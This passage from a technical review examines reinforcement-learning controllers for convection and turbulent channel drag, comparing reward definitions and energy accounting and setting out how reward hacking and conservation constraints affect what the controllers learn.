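In three dimensions, the rolls can bend, branch and run in any horizontal direction. In *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for the control of three-dimensional Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, Vasanth, Rabault and colleagues (2024) covered the bottom wall with 8 × 8 square heaters and held their mean temperature at 2 by the same method. They report Rayleigh numbers (Ra) of 500 and 750, using half the depth as the unit of length. Ra grows with the cube of the depth, so the usual values, based on the full depth, are eight times as large, 4,000 and 6,000. Full-depth values of 500 and 750 would be too low for any convection. Vignon and colleagues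 also use the half-depth, so their Ra of 10⁴ corresponds to 80,000 in the square box of Beintema and colleagues.

Vasanth and colleagues' controller rearranged the irregular rolls into straight, parallel ones running diagonally across the box. The same pattern appears without control at a reported Ra of 400, where convection is weaker. At Ra = 500, the controller lowered the Nusselt number from 1.268 to 1.205. A simple proportional controller, which sets each heater according to the temperature at mid-depth above it, achieved most of the same reduction, reaching 1.215.

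The results at Ra = 750 need a comparison with the uncontrolled flow's own variety. Five uncontrolled runs with identical settings ended in three kinds of state, with mean Nusselt numbers of 1.379, 1.348 and 1.310:

| Uncontrolled state | Runs | Nu before control | Nu with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1 | 1.379 | 1.312 |
| Class 2 | 1 | 1.348 | 1.281 |
| Class 3 | 3 | 1.310 | 1.283 |

From the first state, the controller brought the flow to 1.312, about what three of the five runs reached without control. From the other two states, it brought the flow slightly below the lowest value reached without control. A study that used only the first state would have attributed a 17.7% improvement to the controller, although the flow might have improved as much without it. From the third state, the improvement was 8.7%.

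Vasanth and colleagues also ran the Ra = 500 policy, without retraining, in a box twice as long in both horizontal directions. The policy lowered Nu from 1.246 to 1.211, close to the controlled value of 1.205 in the smaller box. The improvement shrank mainly because the uncontrolled flow in the larger box already carried less heat. Nearly straight diagonal rolls appeared again, which is mild evidence that they do not depend on one particular box length, although the larger box is still periodic.

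Markmann and colleagues tested how well control works as the flow becomes more turbulent. At Ra = 10⁴ in their units, the agent reduced Nu by 33%, from 3.9 to 2.6. The reduction was 15% at 10⁵ and around 10% at higher values, up to 5 × 10⁶. A linear controller did well only in the least turbulent case, and in the most turbulent one it raised Nu from 19.8 to 23.2.

Above Ra = 10⁴ the agents mostly stopped merging cells and settled for a variation on the linear strategy. This was a failure of the search and not of the reward, at least at 10⁵. An agent trained at 10⁴ still merged cells when it was moved to 10⁵, and it lowered Nu more there than the agent that had trained at 10⁵. To help the search, Markmann and colleagues added a bonus to the reward:

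r = (1 − w)(1 − Nu/Nu_base) + w(1 − d/π),

where Nu_base is the highest uncontrolled value, d the largest distance between two cells and w a weight of 0.25 or 0.5. The distance counts as zero once only one cell remains. With this bonus the agents merged cells in every test at 10⁴ and 10⁵, and in some at 10⁶.

The bonus rewards a means of reducing heat transport that the designers had already identified. It could have led the agent away from that goal, because two convection cells that sit close together earn part of the bonus even if they carry no less heat. The results show no such behaviour. The average Nusselt number stayed about the same as without the bonus, and at Rayleigh numbers of 10⁴ and 10⁵ its fluctuations at the end of the run almost disappeared.

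The percentages in these papers look alike but do not measure the same thing:

| Source | Change in reported Nu | Published reduction | Reduction relative to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignon and colleagues | 2.68 to 2.07 | 22.7% | Total Nu |
| Vasanth and colleagues, Ra = 500 | 1.268 to 1.205 | 23.5% | The part of Nu above 1 |
| Markmann and colleagues, Ra = 10⁴ | 3.9 to 2.6 | 33% | Heat carried by the moving fluid only |

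The three-dimensional result is a 5% reduction in total heat flow. Adding conduction back to Markmann and colleagues' figures raises them from 3.9 and 2.6 to 4.9 and 3.6, a reduction of about 27%. They suggest that their agent beat Vignon and colleagues' because a single agent can express more complex strategies. The change of definition accounts for part of the gap, and their agent also trained for 400,000 steps, compared with 70,000 in the earlier study.

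### What the heaters can still do

The constraint fixes the mean temperature of the wall but not how much heat each part of it supplies. In the long run, the net heat entering through the bottom is proportional to Nu, so a reward for low Nu does account for the net heat supplied. This is a real advantage over drag reduction, where the reward leaves out the power used at the wall. But a heater held below the temperature of the fluid above it has to absorb heat. If four segments supply 6, 2, −1 and −3 units, the net is 4, but the equipment has to deliver 8 and remove 4. None of the rewards above penalizes this. They also leave out the heating and cooling of the plate itself each time the settings change, and the simulations simply impose the new temperature.

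Fixing the mean also leaves local extremes possible. Beintema and colleagues and Markmann and colleagues both describe the temperature changes as small, although the limit of 0.75 is three-quarters of the temperature difference between the plates. One spot on the wall can be hotter than the cold plate by 1.75 times that difference, while the spot next to it is hotter by 0.25 times. This contrast might harm a crystal or a heat-sensitive product near the wall more than the convection would. Markmann and colleagues acknowledge that practical systems will add limits on heater temperatures and on how long the heaters can act.

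A controller that also acts on the cold top plate can cheat by warming it. This reduces the temperature difference between the plates, and so the Rayleigh number, as effectively as cooling the bottom plate, so the rule has to fix the mean temperature difference and not just the mean temperature of one plate. In *Stabilizing Rayleigh-Benard convection with reinforcement learning trained on a reduced-order model* (2025), controlling one plate lowered Nu from 7.68 to 6.46, and controlling both lowered it to 5.95.

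A low average Nusselt number (Nu) does not guarantee a steady flow either. Markmann and colleagues found in preliminary tests that simple strategies, such as heating between the cells, could lower Nu substantially while the flow kept fluctuating. Their bonus for merging changed the fluctuations much more than the average. A crystal grower who cares about steadiness would need to include it in the reward, since two policies with the same mean wall temperature and average heat flow can differ widely in how much the flow fluctuates.

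## Turbulent channels from 2023: the cost of pushing fluid through the wall

In the convection studies, the reward for low heat transport also penalized the net heat that the controller supplied. The learned controllers introduced for turbulent channels in 2023 were rewarded for reducing wall friction, but their reward did not account for the power used to push fluid through the wall. In June 2026, two studies dated two days apart measured the energy use of controllers trained on drag alone and reported opposite results. One found controllers that increased the flow's energy dissipation. In the other, a policy trained only on friction still saved about a quarter of the pumping power.

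### One policy for a whole wall

In *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows*, Guastoni, Rabault and colleagues built the set-up that several later studies share. They simulated an open channel, which has a solid wall at the bottom and a frictionless lid on top, so eddies from a second wall don't interfere. Researchers measure speeds near a wall in units of the friction velocity, u_τ = √(τ_w/ρ), where τ_w is the friction force per unit of wall area. They measure distances in wall units of ν/u_τ, and this channel is 180 wall units deep. In a similar channel simulated by Cavallazzi and colleagues, u_τ is about 6.4% of the mean flow speed.

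Training took place in a minimal flow unit, the smallest periodic box in which near-wall turbulence sustains itself. It is about 480 wall units long and 144 wide, which leaves room for one streak, a long ribbon of slow fluid close to the wall. There is an agent at each point of a 16 × 16 grid on the wall, and all 256 agents use the same policy. Each agent observes two velocity components, along the channel and away from the wall, on a plane 15 wall units above it. It then blows or sucks fluid through the wall at any speed up to u_τ. Every agent receives the same reward, the percentage fall in friction averaged over the whole wall and the time between two actions.

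The box has no outlet, so blowing and suction have to cancel. *Policy-DRIFT* (2026), which uses the same sensing height, enforces this by subtracting the mean.

Guastoni and colleagues solved the flow equations at every scale, without an approximate model for the small eddies. They did this partly because a policy might otherwise exploit the model's limitations and then do badly in a more realistic flow. This guards against a fault in the simulator but not against a penalty missing from the reward.

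### What the friction reward left out

The trained policy reduced friction by 43% in the small channel, compared with 26% for opposition control. Guastoni and colleagues then applied it unchanged to a channel with about nine times the wall area and 4,096 agents, where it reduced friction by 30%, compared with 20% for opposition control. A fully laminar flow would have had 73.9% less friction. Not every training run found a policy that reduced drag, and the successful one raised drag briefly before lowering it.

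Guastoni and colleagues state that none of their policies accounts for the energy used by actuation, so the net saving is lower than these percentages. They suggest including this energy in the reward in later work, but do not estimate it. In the small channel, the policy weakened the streak with a wave that travelled along the stream. Work on hand-designed waves in the 2000s showed that travelling blowing and suction can reduce the pressure gradient by doing part of the pumping. The policy's wave may have worked differently, but determining this would require knowing its wall power.

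*Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag* (2022), by Sonoda, Liu and colleagues, published in a journal in 2023, also trained in a minimal channel and tested in a larger one. It used a channel with two solid walls and applied the same policy to both, with zero net mass flux. Skin friction, the target named in the title, likewise excludes the energy the actuators use.

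Zhou, Zhang and Zhu extended the method to faster flows in *Reinforcement-learning-based control of turbulent channel flows at high Reynolds numbers* (2025). They define the power saved per unit of wall area as (τ_w⁰ − τ_w)U_m, where τ_w⁰ is the friction before control and U_m the mean velocity, and also consider pressure fluctuations at the wall. Widening the permitted range of blowing and suction calmed the turbulence between 10 and 30 wall units from the wall, but in the thin layer next to the wall, control made the vertical velocity fluctuations much larger. A reward for low friction favors the calmer region above but includes no separate penalty for driving the layer below.

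### Lower drag and higher dissipation

Cavallazzi, Pérez-Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Drag reduction or reward hacking?*, describe two degenerate controllers that achieve large drag reductions while the total dissipation rises. By the energy budget, the net energy saving at a fixed flow rate is

NES = 1 − D/D₀,

where D is the long-run dissipation with control and D₀ the dissipation without it. If D rises, the saving is negative. A controller with a 30% drag reduction would then be spending more than 30% of the original pumping power at the wall.

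This is reward hacking even under the narrower definition of Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the policy to do worse than a reference such as leaving the flow alone. It can happen even when the simulated physics is correct. Blowing and suction can cancel at every instant, and the energy budget can balance exactly, because the budget only requires that the total energy supplied account for the dissipation, whatever its source. The reward included only the energy supplied by the pump and omitted the energy used for blowing and suction.

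Friction and dissipation can move in opposite directions because they depend on different features of the flow. By the identity of Fukagata, Iwamoto and Kasagi, friction depends on how velocity fluctuations along the channel correlate with those away from the wall, while dissipation depends on the squares of all the velocity gradients. A wall that drives strong, uneven currents through the layer next to it can change the correlation in a way that lowers friction while steepening the gradients, which raises dissipation.

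Cavallazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a penalty for wall power and to the way mean subtraction spreads credit among the agents. The third cause they give is that a memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the current readings alone, cannot resolve the slow cycle it is meant to disrupt.

In that cycle, vortices lift slow fluid into streaks, and the streaks become unstable and produce new vortices. A vortex lasts roughly 10 to 30 time units of ν/u_τ², and the agents in these studies act about every half unit, so one vortex spans about 20 to 60 actions. A single reading doesn't show whether a streak is growing or about to break. Jia and Xu had the same problem behind a cylinder, where their controller needed readings over time to steady the wake.

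A memoryless policy that can't follow the cycle may still raise its reward with a forcing pattern that hardly depends on the flow, such as a wave. This would link the policy's lack of memory to the lack of a penalty on actuation, and the degenerate controllers seem to fit that explanation. In their July study, Cavallazzi and colleagues say they had already reported large-scale travelling patterns for wall controllers whose scores don't depend on how the actuation is distributed.

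Cavallazzi and colleagues' corrected controller has a recurrent policy, which carries an internal state from one action to the next, and each agent senses a wider patch of the flow. The code applies the zero-net-mass rule in a form that restores each agent's credit for its own actions, and the reward counts the true wall power. With these changes, they report what they call a conservative 17% under honest accounting.

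The June result is modest. Opposition control, which has no memory and needs no training, reduces drag by 22% to 23% in comparable channels while using almost no energy to push fluid through the wall. A recurrent policy from the same group outperformed it in July, after further optimisation in a larger channel. But the June figure suggests that part of the apparent lead of learned controllers over hand-designed ones came from leaving out the energy they use at the wall.

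### Why the cube of the amplitude misses the cost

A designer can penalize actuation without measuring pressure by using the strength of the jets. Xia and colleagues did this for their square body, with a penalty proportional to the cube of the jet velocity, which is the right form for the kinetic energy that a jet carries. In a channel, however, most of the wall power is usually pressure work, ∫p v_w dA. Under zero net mass flux, the average of v_w is zero, so the average of p v_w is the covariance of wall pressure and wall velocity. This covariance is positive if the wall tends to blow where the pressure is high and suck where it is low, but the cube of the jet amplitude does not measure that tendency.

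Suppose two equal patches have pressures of 2 and −2 in arbitrary units. If the first blows at 0.5 and the second sucks at 0.5, pressure times velocity is 1 at each patch, so the average pressure work is 1. If the first sucks and the second blows, the average is −1, which means the fluid does work on the actuators. The average of |v_w|³ is 0.125 in both cases.

In a real flow, blowing also changes the pressure. The simplest model is a frictionless stream moving over a wave of blowing and suction with amplitude a. If W is the speed of the stream relative to the wave, the pressure at the wall varies with amplitude ρWa. It is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the wall velocity, so the wall gives energy to the fluid over half of each wavelength and receives the same amount back over the rest. Friction and turbulence shift the timing. If the shift is an angle φ, the average pressure work per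 unit area becomes

½ρWa² sin φ.

The uncontrolled pumping power per unit area is τ_w U_b = ρu_τ²U_b. If the wave has the full permitted amplitude, a = u_τ, and moves relative to the stream at the mean speed, W = U_b, the ratio of the two is simply ½ sin φ. The following values use that model, with all costs as shares of the uncontrolled pumping power:

| Shift φ | Net pressure work | Positive contributions only | Charge of ½ρ\|v_w\|³ |
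|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | −25% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 0° | 0 | 16% | 1.4% |
| 30° | 25% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 1.4% |

The model is far too simple to predict how much power a trained policy would use, but it shows how much the penalty can miss. A wave that drains a quarter of the pumping power and one that returns a quarter of it receive the same small penalty. A degenerate controller would therefore score almost as well with this penalty in the reward as without it.

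Raising the weight on the penalty doesn't fix this. It discourages all strong actuation equally, including strokes that need little work because of their timing. The penalty is also cubic in the amplitude, so halving the amplitude divides the penalty by eight but the pressure work only by four. A policy can therefore reduce its penalty faster than the work it actually does.

Penalizing a controller for the true wall power requires the pressure at every control point, which a simulation already computes. Only the reward uses the pressure, so the controller doesn't need it after training. An efficient controller's covariance is tiny compared with the pumping power, so noise makes an estimate from a short run unreliable.

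### A friction-trained policy that still saves energy

Tonti and Vinuesa reach a more favourable result in *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction*. They trained in the same small open channel and tested each policy in the larger one from 50 starting flows it had not seen. Drag reduction and costs are percentages of the uncontrolled values:

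| Controller | Drag reduction | Wall power | Net energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition control | 23.05 | 0.15 | 22.90 |
| Trained on friction | 31.94 | 5.90 | 26.05 |
| Trained on explanations of velocity | 33.20 | 3.02 | 30.18 |
| Trained on explanations of friction | 34.12 | 2.76 | 31.36 |
| Trained on explanations of friction and pressure | 34.44 | 0.43 | 34.01 |

The friction-trained policy has a reward much like that of Guastoni and colleagues, except that each agent's reward is based on the friction at its own point. Pushing fluid through the wall uses about 18% of the energy the policy saves. On these figures, it is less efficient than the other learned policies, but it still beats opposition control by about three percentage points.

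This policy also changes the flow the most. Sweeps, in which fast fluid moves towards the wall, made up 54.0% of the events on the sensing plane without control, 2.3% under this policy, and 11.3% under the policy that reduced drag the most. Removing nearly all the sweeps took a lot of energy and was not necessary for the largest drag reduction.

### Rewards built from explanations

The other three learned policies in the table have a reward based on SHAP, a method that divides a neural network's prediction among its inputs according to how much each contributed. The reward does not directly include friction or power. Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues (2025) introduced this kind of reward for channel control in *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning*, and Tonti and Vinuesa changed what the network predicts.

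A first network receives the velocity field and predicts some quantity five time units later. SHAP then assigns each point in the flow a vector φ, whose length measures how strongly that point influenced the prediction. Calculating this at every step would take too long, so a second network learns to produce the whole map from the current velocities. The reward is the negative of the map's average strength over the region Ω:

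r = −(1/|Ω|) ∫ ‖φ‖ dΩ.

A policy receives a higher reward when it brings the flow into a state where no region matters much to the network's prediction. Such a state is expected to lack the strong vortices that keep the turbulence going. Beneitez and colleagues had the network predict the future velocity. Tonti and Vinuesa argue that the regions that determine velocity are not necessarily those that determine drag, so they had it predict friction instead. For the best policy, they also trained a network on wall pressure and combined the weights of the two explanation networks, with 80% from friction and 20% from pressure.

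Adding pressure hardly changed the drag reduction, but it cut the wall power from 2.76% to 0.43%. The policies that use more power blow and suck near the permitted limit at almost any wall pressure. The best one uses small velocities and acts mainly where the pressure is close to zero, which Tonti and Vinuesa call pressure-gated actuation. The pressure still varies over a comparable range, so the power falls because the actuation is weaker and no longer correlates with pressure. The actuation also changes more slowly, with a typical time scale of 5.1 units, compared with 1.2 to 2.0 for the other learned policies.

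The reward did not penalize the energy used for actuation, and Tonti and Vinuesa treat the gating as an emergent property. This makes the result interesting but fragile as a safeguard. In a different flow or another training run, a policy that used more energy could still score highly.

The reward also adds a loophole. The networks learned from uncontrolled flow, but a trained policy produces flows unlike any in their training data, so it could in principle reach a state to which the network wrongly assigns low importance. This probably didn't drive the published results, since Tonti and Vinuesa calculated friction and wall power from the simulated flow, not from the explanation network. They chose the 80 to 20 mixture because it performed best, but every mixture they tried saved at least 32.1% net, well above the friction-trained policy. The quoted uncertainties cover different starting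 flows, not repeated training.

### What may explain the difference

The two June studies differ in how they count energy that the fluid returns to the wall, but this can't account for the gap. Tonti and Vinuesa count only the positive contributions, so their figure for energy use can never be lower than the net amount. Cavallazzi and colleagues use total dissipation, which corresponds to the net amount. If Tonti and Vinuesa had used the net amount, their friction-trained policy would have looked even better.

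Limits on blowing and suction are a more plausible factor. Tonti and Vinuesa cap the velocity at u_τ, and pressure work grows roughly with the square of the amplitude, so a looser cap would allow much more waste. But the cap doesn't rule out large waste, since in the wave model above, actuation at exactly this limit could use up to half of the uncontrolled pumping power.

A policy doesn't need memory to be efficient. All of Tonti and Vinuesa's policies are memoryless, and each agent sees only the two velocities directly above its own point, yet one of these policies has the highest net saving in the table. Opposition control is memoryless too. Memory may still help a learning algorithm find something better than a crude wave.

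To express wall power as a share of the original pumping power, it must be divided by ½c_f0U_b³, where c_f0 is the uncontrolled friction coefficient and the density is set to 1. Tonti and Vinuesa's formula divides by c_f0 alone. This is correct if they had already expressed the wall power in units of ½U_b³, which the paper doesn't state. If they hadn't, the missing factor would be 2/(2/3)³ = 6.75, since U_b is 2/3 in their simulation's units.

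The kinetic part of the cost offers a rough check. If half the wall blows at the limit of u_τ while the other half sucks, the blowing carries in kinetic energy at a rate of ¼ρu_τ³ per unit area, about 1.6% of the pumping power. Tonti and Vinuesa describe the friction-trained policy as acting mostly near that limit, but list its kinetic cost as 0.14%. Multiplying that figure by 6.75 gives 0.95%, which fits the description better.

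If the factor really is missing, the results change as follows:

| Controller | Wall power, published | Wall power × 6.75 | Net saving, published | Net saving, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition control | 0.15% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 22.0% |
| Trained on friction | 5.90% | 39.8% | 26.1% | −7.9% |
| Friction and pressure explanations | 0.43% | 2.9% | 34.0% | 31.5% |

The friction-trained policy would then waste energy, which would agree with Cavallazzi and colleagues. The recalculation is inferred from published figures and is not a correction by Tonti and Vinuesa. Their description of the actuation could also overstate how much of the wall is near the limit. Until someone repeats the calculation from the simulation data, the 26% saving is weak evidence that a reward on friction alone is safe. The best policy's advantage over opposition control doesn't depend on the result of that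 calculation.

### Averages over the wall

*Policy-DRIFT* identifies another weakness in rewards for mean drag. An agent can exploit the averaging over the wall to get a high reward without genuinely controlling the flow. The remedy is to compare the flow with a target at every point and score the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference.

With invented friction values for four patches and a target of 0.8 on each, the two kinds of reward give different rankings:

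| Flow | Friction on the four patches | Fall in mean friction | Error against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Uneven | 0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4 | 20% | 0.60 |
| Even | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 15% | 0.05 |

The uneven flow scores better than doing nothing under a reward for mean friction, but worse under the full-field reward. Mean subtraction can't distinguish the two cases, because a wall that blows hard on one half and sucks equally hard on the other has zero net flow through it, just like a wall at rest.

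Whether the uneven flow is a cheat depends on what the engineer wants. The drag on a vehicle is the sum of the friction over its surface, so a lasting 20% fall in mean friction reduces drag however the friction is distributed. The exploit is clearer if the fall is brief or takes a lot of power to produce. A full-field target can then rule out a wasteful pattern, but it can also rule out a useful one that the designer didn't foresee.

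The target also limits energy use only indirectly. If it is a complete velocity field and the controller matches it exactly, the velocity gradients and dissipation match too. But a small velocity error does not guarantee a small error in dissipation. A ripple with a velocity amplitude of 0.01 adds the same amount to the root-mean-square error at any wavelength, but making the wavelength ten times shorter multiplies the ripple's dissipation by 100. Fine-grained blowing and suction could therefore waste power while the flow stays close to the target.

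*Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) recommends penalising actuation energy and violations of mass or momentum conservation to keep agents away from unrealistic manipulations. A mass penalty would have no effect in these channels, because mean subtraction already makes the net flow through the wall zero. The energy penalty is the relevant one, provided that it includes the pressure work. Wang, Suárez and colleagues used net energy saving as the reward in their turbulent wing study in April 2026, two months before the channel studies.

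## How a conservation constraint is enforced, and what it does to learning

On a wall with N equal patches, zero net mass flux means that Σ wᵢ = 0 at every instant, where wᵢ is the velocity at patch i, positive for blowing and negative for suction. A designer can impose this equation at several points between the policy and the flow. The choice affects how well a controller learns, even when every option balances the flow through the wall equally well.

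### Four ways to impose a zero sum

A penalty lowers the reward whenever the sum is not zero. If it grows with the square of the violation, it reduces the violation but never eliminates it. Suppose a net inflow m earns an extra reward of bm, and the designer subtracts λm². The best policy then injects m = b/(2λ), which is positive for every finite λ. With b = 1, the inflow is 0.25 when λ = 2 and 0.025 when λ = 20. A penalty of λ|m| does eliminate the inflow if λ is larger than b. But the designer rarely knows b, and if λ is smaller than b, the policy injects as much as it can. Neither penalty is enough on its own in a periodic channel, where the solver needs an exact balance.

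The simulator can instead correct the actions after the policy has chosen them. Pino and colleagues do this for their four jets by subtracting the mean action from each. The learning algorithm treats the correction as part of an unknown environment. No gradient passes through it, so the algorithm has to infer its effect from the rewards, often with a critic, a second neural network that learns to predict future reward.

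The same subtraction can form the last layer of the policy network. In their July study, Cavallazzi and colleagues smooth the raw actions across neighbouring patches, subtract the mean, multiply by a constant, and do not clip the result. The balance holds for any values of the network's 48,833 parameters. A learning algorithm can also differentiate the subtraction along with the rest of the network.

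A designer can also choose a policy that cannot break the rule. The linear controllers of Pino and colleagues multiply five pressure readings by a table of 20 weights, with a row for each jet and a column for each sensor. If every column sums to zero, the jets balance whatever the pressures are. Pino and colleagues point this out, but leave all 20 weights free and subtract the mean instead. Adding the same number to all four weights in a column then has no effect on the flow, so five of the 20 dimensions they searched are redundant. This may partly explain why two of their methods reached almost the same reward with very different weights.

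They also mention a stricter rule, under which diametrically opposite jets always have opposite flow rates. It halves the number of weights to ten, but also excludes some patterns with no net injection, such as jets that alternate between blowing and suction around the cylinder. It still allows both upper jets to blow while both lower ones suck, which is the pattern behind the sideways-force exploit.

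Suárez and Vinuesa (2024) build the conservation constraint into the actuators. Their three-dimensional cylinder has ten pairs of jets, each pair with zero net flow, so one pair's flow never depends on another pair's action. This leaves ten free values for the 20 jets, whereas requiring only that all 20 flows sum to zero would leave 19.

Like clipping, other nonlinear steps can undo the balancing if they come after it. For example, flow rates of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 add up to zero. Passing them through tanh, an S-shaped function that many networks use to keep outputs between −1 and 1, gives 0.46, 0.46 and −0.76, which add up to 0.16.

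| Method | Is the sum exactly zero? | Does a gradient pass through? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on violations | Not in general | Yes, if the penalty is a formula in the raw actions; otherwise only through the critic |
| Correction in the simulator | Yes | No |
| Projection as the last layer | Yes, for any parameters | Yes, except for a common shift of all actions |
| Balanced weights or pairs | Yes, if no nonlinear step follows | Yes |

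### The derivative of mean subtraction

Let aᵢ be the raw action for patch i. Mean subtraction gives

wᵢ = aᵢ − (1/N) Σ aⱼ,

and its derivative is

∂wᵢ/∂aⱼ = δᵢⱼ − 1/N,

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same patch and 0 otherwise. For four patches, the derivatives are:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| w₂ | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| w₃ | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
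| w₄ | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

Raising a₁ by 0.4 therefore raises w₁ by 0.3 and lowers each of the other three velocities by 0.1. Adding patches makes each of these side effects smaller but doesn't reduce their total. With 256 patches, changing one raw action changes each of the other 255 velocities by only 1/256 as much, but together they change by as much as that patch's own velocity, in the opposite direction.

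Each row of the table adds up to zero, so adding the same amount to every raw action does not change the velocities at the wall. For example, raw actions of 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0 produce the same velocities as 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and therefore the same flow and reward.

The second set is much worse for learning if the raw actions come from a tanh. The slope of tanh at a raw action a is 1 − a², which is 1 when a is 0, 0.19 when a is 0.9 and 0.02 when a is 0.99. Once the raw actions have drifted close to the limit, changing the network's weights barely changes them. Someone monitoring only the reward and the wall velocities could miss this drift until learning had stalled.

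### How the credit gets lost

When many agents act at once, policy-gradient training has to estimate how much each agent's action contributed to the reward, a task called credit assignment. In *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows*, all 256 agents receive the same wall-averaged reward, which mixes the effect of each agent's action with the effects of the other 255. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives that the variance of the policy-gradient update grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, and argues that better credit assignment reduces the problem.

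A common measure of an agent's credit is the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without that agent's action. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) calculates it exactly by replaying one step of a simulated fire with one agent's action left out. On a wall where the mean is subtracted from the actions, leaving out one raw action changes the velocity at every patch because it changes the mean, so the comparison no longer isolates what happened at that agent's own patch.

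In an invented example, the reward is the sum of each patch's velocity times a local gain, and the gains are 3, 1, 1 and −1. Starting from a wall at rest, one agent at a time raises its raw action by 0.4:

| Agent | Local gain | Change in reward from its own patch | Change in total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Blowing at patch 2 helps somewhat there, but the subtraction makes the other three patches apply suction, which cancels the benefit. An algorithm that credits each agent with the effect at its own patch would reward agents 2 and 3 for blowing harder, with no overall gain.

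A policy shared by all agents makes this error worse, because some of its parameters, such as a constant added to the output, change every raw action at once. An algorithm that ignored the subtraction would calculate that raising this constant earns 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 4 per unit, although the true value is 0. It would keep raising the constant until the raw actions saturated, with no effect on the wall. The drift can therefore be systematic as well as random.

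Cavallazzi and colleagues reported in June that the projection couples the agents' outputs and removes the per-agent credit that the policy gradient needs. In July they described a central critic that has to estimate each patch's contribution while the constraint couples the patches. The critic's estimates get worse as the number of patches grows, which is one reason for training in a small box.

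The constraint preserves the information, however. In the example, every agent has a well-defined effect on the total reward, and an algorithm can calculate it by accounting for the subtraction.

### Differentiating the projection

The June study's repair is a differentiable projection. For mean subtraction, the chain rule gives

∂R/∂aⱼ = Σ gᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) = gⱼ − ḡ,

where R is the reward, gᵢ its derivative with respect to wᵢ, and ḡ the average of these derivatives. Training therefore subtracts the mean from the gradients on the way back, just as the network subtracts it from the actions on the way forward. The gains of 3, 1, 1 and −1 become 2, 0, 0 and −2, and multiplying these by 0.4 reproduces the last column of the table. The extra calculation costs almost nothing. How much it helped in practice is hard to tell from the June study's headline result of 17%, because that controller included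 several other changes.

Results from robots and other systems are more mixed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) studies projections that replace a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, and compares a projection inside the environment with a differentiable projection inside the policy. Mean subtraction is one such projection, because of all the sets of values that add up to zero, the values aᵢ − ā, where ā is the mean raw action, are the closest to the raw actions.

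The two versions are identical for one class of algorithm, which includes A2C. A2C's policy samples actions from a learned distribution. The algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the raw actions, and its critic predicts reward from the state alone. Markgraf and colleagues prove that it makes exactly the same updates in both versions. The proof is for a single agent, so it doesn't cover the case where each patch needs its own credit.

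The versions perform differently with TD3, an algorithm whose deterministic policy follows the critic's gradient with respect to the action. The projection in the environment did clearly better on three of four tasks, and several runs with the differentiable version failed to converge. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to "action aliasing", in which many raw actions lead to the same permitted action. The projection's derivative is always zero along the direction in which those raw actions differ. A critic trained on raw actions should also be flat in that direction, but its errors can leave a slope that happens to help the policy learn.

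These results only partly apply to wall control. Markgraf and colleagues study limits, such as keeping a quadrotor within a safe range. The best action may lie well inside the limit, and a zero derivative then gives the learner no direction toward it. Under a zero-sum rule, raw actions that differ only in the direction where the derivative is zero produce the same flow, so the learner can't miss a better action there, and the remaining danger is saturation.

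Markgraf and colleagues' remedy also suits control at the wall. They penalise the squared distance between the raw action and the permitted one, and also try a second critic that predicts future penalties. Using the better of these two for each task, the differentiable version matched or beat the environment version with its own penalty. For mean subtraction, the squared distance is Nā². Cavallazzi and colleagues' July objective contains a term of the same form, 2ā² averaged over time, and their gradient training used the same weight. Since the last layer already guarantees zero net flow, this penalty only keeps the raw actions away from their limits. A constant raw mean of 0.1 lowers the objective as much as losing two percentage points of drag reduction. The controller they finally chose had a total penalty of 0.015 from this and three other terms, so its raw mean was typically below 0.09.

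### Scoring whole episodes

The July study also tests an evolution strategy, which treats the simulation and the network together as a black box and needs no per-patch credit. It starts with the parameters of a gradient-trained policy and draws 12 random perturbations. Adding and subtracting each one gives 24 candidates, and each candidate controls the flow for a complete episode from the same starting state. The code ranks the 24 scores and moves the parameters towards the perturbations that ranked higher than their mirror images. The next generation starts from the new parameters.

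This procedure uses neither the derivative of the wall velocity nor a separate reward for each patch, so the coupling between patches does no harm. Subtracting the mean inside the network also helps, because every perturbed candidate still has zero net flow. If the policy had only learned to balance the flow, random changes to its weights would probably upset that balance.

Each episode gives the strategy only one number. Vignon and colleagues use this limitation to argue for reinforcement learning over other black-box methods, because an agent that receives a reward after every action can distinguish good sequences from bad ones within the same episode. Twelve perturbations also explore very little of a space with 48,833 dimensions. Cavallazzi and colleagues therefore use the strategy only for refinement, and expect that a search from random parameters would use up its episodes finding the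 region that gradient training had already found. The 24 episodes can run at the same time, however, whereas their gradient training has to collect episodes one after another because each episode changes the policy for the next.

### One policy for every patch

Most of the wall controllers apply a single policy at every patch. This gives the controller translation symmetry and greatly reduces the training needed, because one network with a single output replaces a network with 256 outputs, and every patch supplies experience for it. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* counts 256 independent trajectories from each control step. These are unlikely to be as useful for training as 256 separate simulations, because the small box has room for only one streak and mean subtraction links all the actions.

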